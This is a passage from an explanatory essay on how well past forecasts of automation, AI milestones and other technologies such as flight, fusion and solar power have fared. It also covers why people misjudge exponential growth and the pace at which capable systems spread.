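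Frey and Osborne started with 702 occupations, which covered 138 million jobs. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled by hand the 70 they felt most confident about. An occupation counted as automatable only if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine ratings of what each job demands, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations was automatable. They called anything above 70% high risk.

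The 47% is the share of jobs in occupations that scored above a chosen cutoff, so a different cutoff would change the figure. To check the model, Frey and Osborne hid half of the labels and had it predict them. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model ranked the automatable one higher about 90% of the time. The judgments behind the labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but they could all have been wrong in the same way.

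Many readers took the figure to mean that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to forecast changes in the mix of occupations, and they left out any new jobs that technology might create. But they encouraged the stronger reading in places, writing that computers were likely to replace most workers in transport and logistics, and the bulk of office support staff, in a first wave.

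The first of their two decades ended in 2023, when more Americans had jobs than in 2010. That disproves the popular version of the prediction but not the original, because people can go on doing a job that a machine could do, as Herbert Simon expected in 1960. Since the number of years is "unspecified", nothing that happens by 2033 will strictly disprove the original. The claim about transport workers is easier to check, and so far it looks much too early. Robotaxis operate in a few cities, and most driving jobs still need a person.

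### Amodei on code and entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set much shorter deadlines in 2025. In March, at a Council on Foreign Relations event (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), he said he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In May he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

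| Amodei's prediction | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | due |
| AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | due |
| AI matches Nobel Prize winners in many fields and can do any remote work | March 2027 to March 2029 | open |
| AI "could" eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2026 to May 2030 | open |

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. As a claim about all software, the first prediction almost certainly failed. In April 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at more than 30%. For the prediction to hold, that share would have had to nearly triple in five months at one of the companies best placed to use AI, and other companies would have had to match it. The prediction may have been closer to the truth inside Anthropic and other companies whose programmers rely most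 heavily on AI.

Even if the 90% figure were correct, it would be weak evidence about programmers' jobs. Amodei said in the same answer that people would still have to specify what a program should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as some of this work remained, but he also expected it to take over these "little islands" eventually. Typing code is a small part of the job, as the modest speed-up that METR measured among programmers suggests.

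The prediction about entry-level jobs can't be proved wrong before May 2030, and the word "could" will leave room for argument even then. If such jobs do become scarce, it will also be hard to establish the cause, because firms hire fewer beginners when interest rates rise or after hiring too many people. Researchers would need to compare jobs that AI can do with similar jobs that it can't, and check that hiring in the two groups had not begun to diverge before the technology arrived.

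### Why capable systems spread slowly

One cause of delay is that some mistakes are rare but very costly. Suppose that human drivers have one fatal crash for every 100 million miles, which is close to the American average. A driverless fleet that was exactly as dangerous would still have a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash:

chance of no fatal crash = *e*^(−300 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05

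Even a company with a perfect record would therefore need about 300 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars are safer than people in this respect. That is as far as 25,000 ordinary cars together travel in a year. A large change to the software also makes the earlier miles less informative.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and other games in a few hours. Developers of both used a loop in which better performance produced better data, which in turn improved performance. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harming anyone, but the loop for driverless cars took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as was safe.

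Tests can also miss failures that appear only in real use. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed highly accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Such a prescription predicts sepsis very well in old records, but it doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet made the diagnosis.

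Licensing and liability add to the delay. Waymo needed approval from Nevada's transport regulator to charge for rides in Las Vegas, and from California's to expand to Sacramento and San Diego. Gans reports that the maker of a radiology model must obtain new approval each time it retrains the model. Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because a faulty program could harm many patients, while a doctor's mistake usually harms one.

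Most jobs also consist of many tasks. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis, and the rest on work such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the diagnosis instantly, each radiologist could handle 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as many cases. A hospital with a fixed number of cases would then need a third fewer radiologists. But if doctors ordered 50% more scans because they were cheaper and faster, the hospital would need as many radiologists as before. The job forecast depends on how demand responds, and experts on neural networks have no special knowledge of that.

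### Electric motors in factories

Reorganising work around a new machine is often the slowest step. The economic historian Paul David made electric motors the standard example in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a paper on why computers had done so little for productivity by the 1980s. Factories probably began using electric motors in 1883, but in 1899, according to David (1990), the motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light.

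Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories changed over the next few decades:

- **Steam power.** A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.
- **One large motor.** Owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a mill in Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
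- **Group drive.** Several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines.
- **Unit drive.** Each machine had its own motor, so the factory no longer needed shafts.

The large gains came only with unit drive. Owners could now place machines in the order that materials moved through the factory, instead of lining them up under a shaft. They could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, because the walls no longer had to support heavy equipment. They could also shut down one section without stopping the others. Devine's figures imply that manufacturing output per hour of work rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% over the next ten years.

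David's main explanation for the delay is that owners would have lost money by scrapping steam-powered factories that still worked. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's further point that architects and engineers needed years of experience to work out the details of the new design in many industries and places.

But electricity was only one cause of the productivity surge of the 1920s. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, point out that the real price of power from regional utilities fell substantially only after 1914 to 1917. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. The delay of about forty years depended on the circumstances of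 the time, so another technology might spread faster or slower.

David and Wright put the electric share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. The ratio of electric to other power rose from about 1:19 in 1899 to 1:1 in 1919 and 4:1 in 1929, doubling roughly every five years. Someone who knew only the 1899 share could easily have dismissed electric motors as a failure, but the growth rate would have been a much better guide to what came next.

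### How widely people use AI

The same caution applies to early figures on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults using generative AI in August 2024. Most used it infrequently, so their use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That estimate is uncertain, since the top of the range is seven times the bottom. The study's estimate of the gain in labour productivity, 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, is equally uncertain because it is a quarter of the share of hours at each end.

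By one measure, generative AI spread faster than the personal computer. It reached 40% of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while computers reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this measure ignores the hours people spent using each technology, and that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot. They think it quite possible that AI has spread more slowly.

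Their point about hours is good, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as a user. Their point about cost is weaker, because AI would still be spreading faster even if the reason is that it is cheap and runs on devices people already own. A forum post, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, also criticizes "somewhat twisted choices of relative measure" in this part of their essay.

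The 2024 figures are also old for this field. AI companies' revenue has grown rapidly since then, which suggests that customers use AI much more, but revenue does not measure how much more they produce with it.

### Decades or years?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity, computers and the internet did. In their view, most of AI's benefits and risks come from its use, so its effects would be gradual even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Companies would still have to develop products for each industry, and much of what an organisation knows is not written down where an AI could learn it. They call this forecast their median expectation and give no probabilities.

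AI 2027 and other forecasts of faster change put more weight on AI's ability to speed up AI research, where many of the usual obstacles hardly apply. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without a licence or a customer, and a failed experiment usually uses up only time and computing power. If METR's estimate is right, progress at Anthropic has accelerated, which suggests that AI has begun to speed up research there. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of that and reply that better models still have to come into wide use. Their reply is strongest for medicine and driving, where even an excellent system must build up a safety record, and weakest for work where the main obstacle is that current models are unreliable.

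Others think firms will be able to use future AI with little reorganisation. Amodei expects systems that can do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take months. A firm could give such a system an email account and assign it work as it would a new remote employee. This resembles the factory owner's first step of swapping a steam engine for a motor, which brought only small gains. But that owner saved mainly on power, while a firm that replaces an employee saves a salary. Even a clumsy replacement could therefore be profitable, so firms might make it before redesigning their work.

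*AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that AI's effects could arrive slowly and still be unlike those of any earlier technology. Evidence about speed therefore can't show how large the change will be.

The data count against the fastest forecasts for driving and medicine. If robotaxi rides in California keep growing by 50% a year, they will take nearly six years to increase tenfold, and even then there will be only about one ride a day for every 76 residents. The evidence on office work is much less clear, because both sides would expect many users and small gains in output in the early years. They disagree about what happens once a system can do nearly all of a remote worker's job. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that employers would take decades to adapt, even in jobs that need no licence, such as customer service. A sharp fall in employment in those jobs within a few years of such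 a system's release would be strong evidence against their argument.

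## How forecasts of other technologies have fared

Forecasts of aircraft, nuclear energy and solar panels have often been wrong by decades, as have forecasts of AI. Comparing their records helps show whether AI is unusually hard to predict. The best-known forecasts are mostly failures, so studies that grade whole lists of forecasts are better evidence.

### Flight and atomic energy

In November 1908 Wilbur Wright told the Aéro-Club de France that in 1901 he had said to his brother Orville that man "would not fly for fifty years". The brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903. Wilbur added that he had distrusted himself as a prophet ever since.

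Wilbur Wright was recalling a private remark seven years later, and accounts of it differ. Elsewhere he remembered saying that people would fly one day, but not within the brothers' lifetime. In Fred Kelly's authorised biography, the wait is a thousand years. He was pessimistic in every version, with good reason, because the brothers' 1901 glider had produced much less lift than published tables had led them to expect. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested up to 200 wing shapes and found better ones. Wilbur knew as much about the problem as anyone alive, but he didn't foresee how soon he would solve it.

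The New York Times knew less about the subject and was further off. On 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac River, an editorial suggested that a working one might take "one million to ten million years". The Wrights flew 69 days later. The writer got this figure by comparing the work of engineers with evolution, since it takes a very long time for birds to evolve wings. The tone was mocking, so the number was hardly a serious estimate. Some well-informed people expected much faster progress, and the US War Department had given Langley $50,000 for his machine.

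Russell's story about Rutherford and Szilard is also oversimplified. Speaking in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". According to the next day's report in The Times, he was discussing experiments that bombarded atoms with protons. Those experiments used far more energy than they released, and he was right that they would never be a useful source of power.

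Szilard read the report in London. By his own later account, he was crossing a street when he realised that a reaction could sustain itself if an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He applied for a patent in 1934 but didn't know which element would work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium splits in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining reactor in December 1942, nine years after the speech. Rutherford had given no date. His mistake was to dismiss atomic power in general because the one method he knew was hopeless.

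### Fusion and solar power

Forecasters of fusion power, which comes from joining light atomic nuclei, have been too optimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In 1960 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke imagined factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, "perhaps before the end of this century".

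In December 2022 an experiment in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. If that counts as controlled fusion, it came 47 years later than Bhabha predicted. However, the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no fusion plant supplies electricity yet.

The planned start of ITER, a large experimental fusion reactor in France, has moved back. In 2006 its backers expected to switch it on in 2016. In 2024 they proposed to begin research in 2034, again ten years away, but with a more complete machine than they had first planned to start with.

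Low funding explains part of the delay in fusion power. A 1976 US government plan projected a demonstration reactor in about 1990 with maximum effort, in about 2005 with moderate effort, and never if funding stayed flat. Spending later fell below even the flat level, so the plan's optimistic dates were never tested under the funding they assumed.

Official projections for solar power, by contrast, were too low. In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected that the world's solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. Capacity passed 244 gigawatts in 2016. The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, but capacity had grown by nearly 40% a year since 2000. Extending that rate would have given 244 gigawatts in 2016.

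The IEA calls such projections scenarios rather than forecasts because they assume that governments adopt no new policies. Governments did adopt new policies, but the agency kept underestimating solar power for years afterwards. Solar power probably did so much better than fusion partly because factories make panels by the million and can improve each batch, while a single large fusion experiment takes decades to build.

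### Lists graded decades later

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Each expert rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant one that might still come true.

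In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The cutoff is fairly strict, since a forecast with seven 2s and one 3 averages 2.125 and fails. The forecasts that judges marked as most accurate included satellite broadcasts direct to homes and widespread business use of computers. They gave the worst mark to human hibernation for hours or days.

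Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that they would agree with 90% to 95% of the opinions that gave these innovations "a great likelihood" of arriving by 2000. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true. He supports this reading with a second list that they called less likely. Their betting odds for that list imply chances of 17% to 83%, so the chances for the first list should have been above 83%.

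If the forecasters had given each of the 100 forecasts a 90% chance, and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. Even if "a great likelihood" meant only 65%, their score would be 0.29, still worse than 0.25.

A later study reports a much higher success rate over a similar period. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a think tank's report and a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with four to ten of them rating each one. The average rating was 0.76.

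These judges used an easier standard, counting a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype, a product for sale, or a system in use, even experimentally. The forecast of driverless cars by 2020 counted as correct because Waymo had opened its service in part of the Phoenix area. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because armies may not buy a weapon until they need it, but it doesn't measure whether a technology has changed anything.

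They made other choices that affect the result, such as leaving out statements too vague to assess and treating "possible, if research succeeds" as a plain prediction. When the judges disagreed, they chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the people they considered most knowledgeable. They also give a figure of 89%, which they reached by counting as correct any forecast that pointed to a promising and active area of research, which would include a forecast of fusion power by 2000.

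Neither result accounts for how difficult the forecasts were. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 or the 1990s how likely they thought the same innovations were, so a score of 45% on bold forecasts may reflect more skill than 76% on safe ones. Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they didn't count important technologies the forecasters failed to mention.

Both studies found that some fields are easier to predict than others. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than half in any of the other eight fields. Military forecasts about sensors, communications and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright suggested that computers and communications equipment were easier to forecast because they were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. That would also explain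 why Moravec predicted hardware speeds well, but steady improvement in hardware doesn't help much with predicting what programs will be able to do.

### The dispute over futurists' records

Karnofsky wanted to test the common objection that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. He had a stake in the answer because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. He paid the research firm Arb to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their predictions.

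As Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Arb searched about a third of the three writers' nonfiction and ignored their fiction. Its graders marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, a group that includes near misses. They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

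| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out the ambiguous | Correct, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

On predictions rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Asimov was right in 10 of 21 clear cases, Clarke in 14 of 24 and Heinlein in 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

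Karnofsky considers this record fine for writers who were guessing with little effort. He argues that recent forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust, because the forecasters have spent thousands of hours on them and state probabilities. He thinks people should take these forecasts seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's.

Several things weaken this argument. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed the average time range of the same writer's dated ones. Only 18 of the 389 clear cases were difficult, dated predictions about what technology would be able to do. Some statements that Arb marked as correct could hardly have been wrong, such as one that society "may well" make full use of computers' power to foster creativity. More effort also doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Cotra's report was far more careful than anything in Arb's collection, but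 its assumption about algorithms was badly wrong.

A stricter grader would exclude predictions too vague to be proved wrong and count the rest as correct only if they came true exactly as worded. By that standard, several well-known futurists score 10% or less. Kurzweil scores about 7% on one list of his predictions, far less than he or Armstrong's volunteers gave him. Strict grading is useful to someone who wants to bet on an exact claim and date, but less useful to someone who wants to know roughly what is coming, because it treats a device that arrives a year late the same as one that never arrives.

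Arb's graders also made some questionable decisions that lowered the writers' scores. One reader of Karnofsky's essay noticed that they had marked Heinlein wrong for claiming in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, even though Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth 12 years later.

### Predicting that something will come and predicting when

The lowest success rate comes from a study that counted forecasts as successful only if their dates were roughly right. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) allowed an error of up to 30% of the predicted wait, early or late, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event came between 2007 and 2013. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 or more years ahead did.

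Long-range forecasters did worse even though the allowed error, in years, grows with the length of the forecast. The study excluded forecasts for more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so the 14% is weak evidence about forecasts for a whole lifetime.

Researchers can score the same forecast differently depending on the rule they use. Suppose someone in 2000 predicted a weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would call the forecast entirely true, because the weapon existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would call it a failure, because their 30% rule required the weapon to arrive between 2014 and 2026. Much of the gap between 14% and 76% may therefore arise because Kott and Perconti checked whether a technology existed by the predicted date, while Fye and colleagues checked when it arrived.

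The study was part of a project for the US Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the researchers first checked 310 forecasts. In an extension of the work, they took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and found enough evidence to check 1,055. Most forecasting methods did better than random guessing. But the researchers couldn't build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate, even though they had recorded nine features of each forecast.

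In the 2013 study, only two of those nine features, the method and the time range, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasters who extended numerical trends were the most accurate about dates. Forecasts made by asking experts predicted the most events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that asking experts works best for predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods work best for predicting when.

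That conclusion fits the solar case, where a simple trend predicted the date better than the IEA's analysts did. It fits fusion less well, because physicists have been confident for seventy years that fusion power will come, and nobody yet knows whether they are right. Predictions without a deadline also have an unfair advantage, because they can come true at any time and no missed date can prove them wrong.

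Sources agree less about whether forecasters tend to expect things too soon. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on impressions from reading many old predictions, suggests that futurists judge fairly well what will be feasible but are often too optimistic about dates. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. Both could be right, because futurists who write for the public have more reason to offer exciting dates than people who write government and industry reports.

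AI forecasts don't look unusually bad by these standards. The first AI researchers predicted dates that were too early, like the physicists who promised fusion, and recent forecasters of benchmark scores have often been too cautious, like the IEA. A prediction that an AI milestone will arrive in 15 years is most comparable to the forecasts for 11 to 20 years ahead. About six in seven of those failed, even though a 15-year prediction would count as a success if the milestone arrived at any time in a nine-year period around the chosen date.

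## Why people misjudge the pace of change

The eight sets of forecasts went wrong in both directions. In this table, "too early" means people expected something sooner than it came, and "too late" means it came sooner than they expected.

| Forecasts | Who made them, and how | How far ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI researchers | Founders of the field, by judgment | 10 to 50 years | Too early |
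| Public predictions since 1950 | Researchers, futurists and writers, mostly by judgment | About 10 to over 75 years | Those already due were too early; most are still open |
| Computing power | Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra, by extending trends | 10 to 40 years | Mixed: Moravec's first date for AI was too early, Cotra's growth rates were too low |
| Surveys since 2016 | AI researchers, by quick judgment | A few years to over a century | Mixed for the 2016 panel, too late for the 2022 panel |
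| Contests on test scores | Practised forecasters and experts, by stated probabilities | Months to a few years | Mostly too late |
| AI 2027 | A small team, by trends and a scenario | 1 to 3 years | Somewhat too early for 2025; the rest is open |
| Drivers, radiologists and office jobs | Executives and researchers, by judgment | Months to 20 years | Too early for widespread effects |
| Other technologies | Engineers, agencies and futurists, by many methods | 10 to 50 years | Mixed: fusion too early, solar power too late |

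The founders of AI expected general intelligence decades too soon, while forecasters in the early 2020s underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise. The two groups were predicting different things, so their errors don't by themselves show a shift from optimism to caution. It is not yet clear whether today's forecasts of general intelligence are too early or too late.

Board games allow a fairer comparison. In 1957 Herbert Simon expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1997 an astrophysicist thought a computer might need a hundred years to win at Go, but it took 19. The first forecast was too early and the second too late, though these are only two forecasts by two people.

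Predictions about AI's effect on work have mostly been too early. The main exception is revenue, which grew faster in 2025 than even a group of optimistic forecasters expected. A factor that pushes everyone's forecasts in one direction can therefore explain only some of the results in the table.

### Extending growth in a straight line

A quantity that starts at 1 reaches 64 if it doubles six times, but only 7 if it grows by 1 six times. Both kinds of growth give 2 after the first step, and after the second they give 4 and 3, so someone who confuses them won't notice the mistake for a while.

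People often underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed participants several years of an exponentially growing index and asked them to predict a later value by intuition. Nine in ten gave less than half the correct figure. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, illustrate the problem with an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. At the same growth rate, it should reach 22,026 five years later.

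They summarise the 1975 results with a simple model. If the quantity really grows by a factor of *e*^*b* each year, people extend it as if the factor were:

perceived yearly growth = *α* × *e*^(*βb*)

Someone who extends the series correctly has an *α* and a *β* of 1. For most participants, *β* was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example, *b* is 1, so the index grows 2.72-fold a year. A person with a *β* of 0.20 and an *α* of 1 perceives growth of only 1.22-fold a year and predicts about 400, which is less than the 613 they would get by adding the last yearly increase, 93, five more times.

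In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the 1975 experiment flawed but accepts its conclusion. Later experiments support it too. In one from March 2020, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average answers lay almost on a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and the growth they implied was 45.7% too small.

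The size of the error depends on how people see the data. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that a longer series doesn't help, but other changes do:

- **Falling numbers.** Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students series of numbers that shrank exponentially. About a quarter of those who had to predict a later value got it right.
- **Doubling times.** *Intuition and exponential growth* describes an experiment on a disease for which the correct answer was about a million cases. People who read that cases grew by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000. Those who read that cases doubled every three days gave 256,000.
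- **Logarithmic charts.** On these charts each doubling takes up the same height. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, underestimates were largest on ordinary charts, and some predictions from logarithmic ones were close to the target.

METR reports how long AI's time horizon takes to double, so its readers have an easier task than most of these participants did. But two thirds of the participants who were given a doubling time of three days got the answer wrong.

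Solar power is the case that best fits this explanation. The International Energy Agency's 2009 projection amounted to about 10.5 gigawatts of new capacity a year until 2030, but the world added about 32 gigawatts a year up to 2016. However, the agency's analysts understood compound growth, and they had assumed that governments would adopt no new policies.

Straight-line extrapolation explains the errors in AI forecasts less well. Cotra compounded her growth rates correctly but chose rates that were too low. The forecasters who underestimated AI revenue expected it to double or triple in a year, so they weren't assuming straight-line growth either. The early researchers made the opposite error and expected progress to be faster than it was. Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon as writing in the same period, in 1963, that people "extrapolate into the future along a straight line" and so make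 predictions that are usually far too conservative.

The tendency to underestimate exponential growth can also make people too optimistic, if a problem's difficulty grows exponentially. The first AI programs stalled because the number of possibilities multiplied with every step. A researcher who pictured that number growing linearly would have expected a program that solved small puzzles to solve large ones soon.

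### Easy first steps and hard everyday skills

The first-step fallacy, the belief that success with a simple system is a first step toward a practical one, explains much of the founders' optimism. It also applies to predictions about driverless cars and radiology. When a car can drive across a city, or a program can detect one disease in one type of scan, most of the work seems to be done.

Suppose a driverless car needs human help once every 100 miles, and its maker can't remove the human until it needs help only once every 100,000 miles. Its reliability must improve a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings. Even if reliability doubles every year, the maker can't remove the human for about ten years, although the car already seems competent to a passenger.

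In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec described a related mistake, which is judging how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it feels to us. He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that it was very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that our ancestors evolved these abilities over hundreds of millions of years, so we see and move without effort and don't notice how much computation it takes. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels difficult, but a machine may need less computation for it.

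Shannon made a similar observation in 1961, saying that computers did long calculations easily but found pattern recognition, judgment and insight unusually hard. Half a century later, many AI researchers still expected AI to master everyday skills first. The 2016 survey panel thought AI would fold laundry as well as a person in about five years but would take 35 years to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition. If DeepSeek's 2025 result counts, AI reached the Putnam milestone in nine years, while nobody has clearly shown a robot that folds laundry at a shop employee's speed.

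Moravec's paradox explains why forecasters get the order of milestones wrong, but it is a poor guide to when they will happen. Recognising images and translating between languages were on Shannon's list of hard problems, and computers now do both well. People also tend to remember the surprising cases better than the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both.

Neither idea explains the contests. Forecasters who had fallen for the first-step fallacy would have overestimated scores on MATH, and they badly underestimated them.

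### Progress that people don't notice until it passes them

Go programs improved for decades before most people paid attention. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and a weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap. The number of extra stones a program needs for an even game roughly measures how far it is behind its opponent.

In 1997, after Deep Blue won at chess, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told the New York Times that it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". He reasoned that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months, the reporter recalled in a later Times article republished by Deccan Herald. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest programs, said that Deep Blue's kind of brute-force search was worthless for Go.

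| Date | Program | Opponent and result |
|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | Many Faces of Go | Lost to a strong amateur despite a 29-stone handicap |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Beat the former Japanese champion Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone handicap |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Lost an even match to the amateur Franz-Josef Dickhut, but won the first game |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 without a handicap |
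| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 |

The first game comes from *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, the second from Wei's *Notch one more for computers*, and the others from Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. Writers often quote Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, as guessing in 2014 that a computer would need about ten more years to beat a top professional without a handicap, but it took two. DeepMind kept the win over Fan Hui quiet until January 2016, when Ritter's *Beyond chess* and other articles reported it.

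Anyone who asked only whether computers could beat professional Go players on even terms would have heard "no" in both 1998 and 2014, although the handicaps show that programs had covered most of the distance by then. The handicaps fell by 25 stones in under 15 years, or about 1.7 a year. At that rate, the four stones remaining in March 2013 would have been gone by the middle of 2015. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional, on even terms that October.

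This calculation is much easier in hindsight. It uses two games against opponents of different strength, and a handicap stone doesn't always represent the same amount of skill. AlphaGo also relied on neural networks that earlier programs lacked. Unnoticed progress can't explain Coulom's eight-year error, because he knew the handicaps better than almost anyone. Unnoticed progress better explains Hut's error, since he judged the programs by the fact that a beginner could soon beat them.

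Test scores can hide progress in the same way, because a problem usually counts only if the final answer is right. If a problem takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of such problems (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If it improves to 95% per step, it solves about 60%. A moderate improvement in reasoning then shows up as a sudden leap in its score. This may partly explain why the MATH result surprised the forecasters so much, and why the 2022 survey panel missed the milestones that ChatGPT reached three months later.

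A failure to notice early progress doesn't explain why people misjudged the pace of change in solar power or driverless cars. Agencies published figures for solar capacity every year, and progress in driverless cars attracted attention long before the cars could replace drivers.

### Little chance to learn from mistakes

People who predict human-level AI get no practice and don't quickly find out whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala list other conditions that affect how well experts judge, drawing on reviews by Shanteau (1992) and Kahneman and Klein (2009). Experts do better when they can divide a problem into parts and analyse it objectively, and worse when the situation keeps changing. The only condition Armstrong and Sotala found clearly in AI forecasters' favour is that everyone expects them to make some errors.

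AI researchers don't get much practice with easier forecasts. Only 45 of about 740 respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey had also answered in 2016, according to Alexander, so hardly any could have learned from their own earlier answers.

Forecasters can learn from a new AI release what AI can do, but not whether their predicted dates are right. Alexander follows a Metaculus question about when a fairly undemanding form of general AI will arrive. The forecast began at 2055 and moved to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, but forecasters later added back about 15 years for no obvious reason. The date moved earlier again in April 2022, when Google published a paper on its model PaLM that mostly confirmed what people already suspected about larger models.

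Settled forecasts on Metaculus are more useful. On 1,373 yes-or-no questions, its forecasters scored 1.25 points better than a simple formula based on how often events had happened before. On the 56 questions about AI, they scored only 0.88 points better. Alexander notes that the AI questions may have been harder, or the site's users may know more about other subjects.

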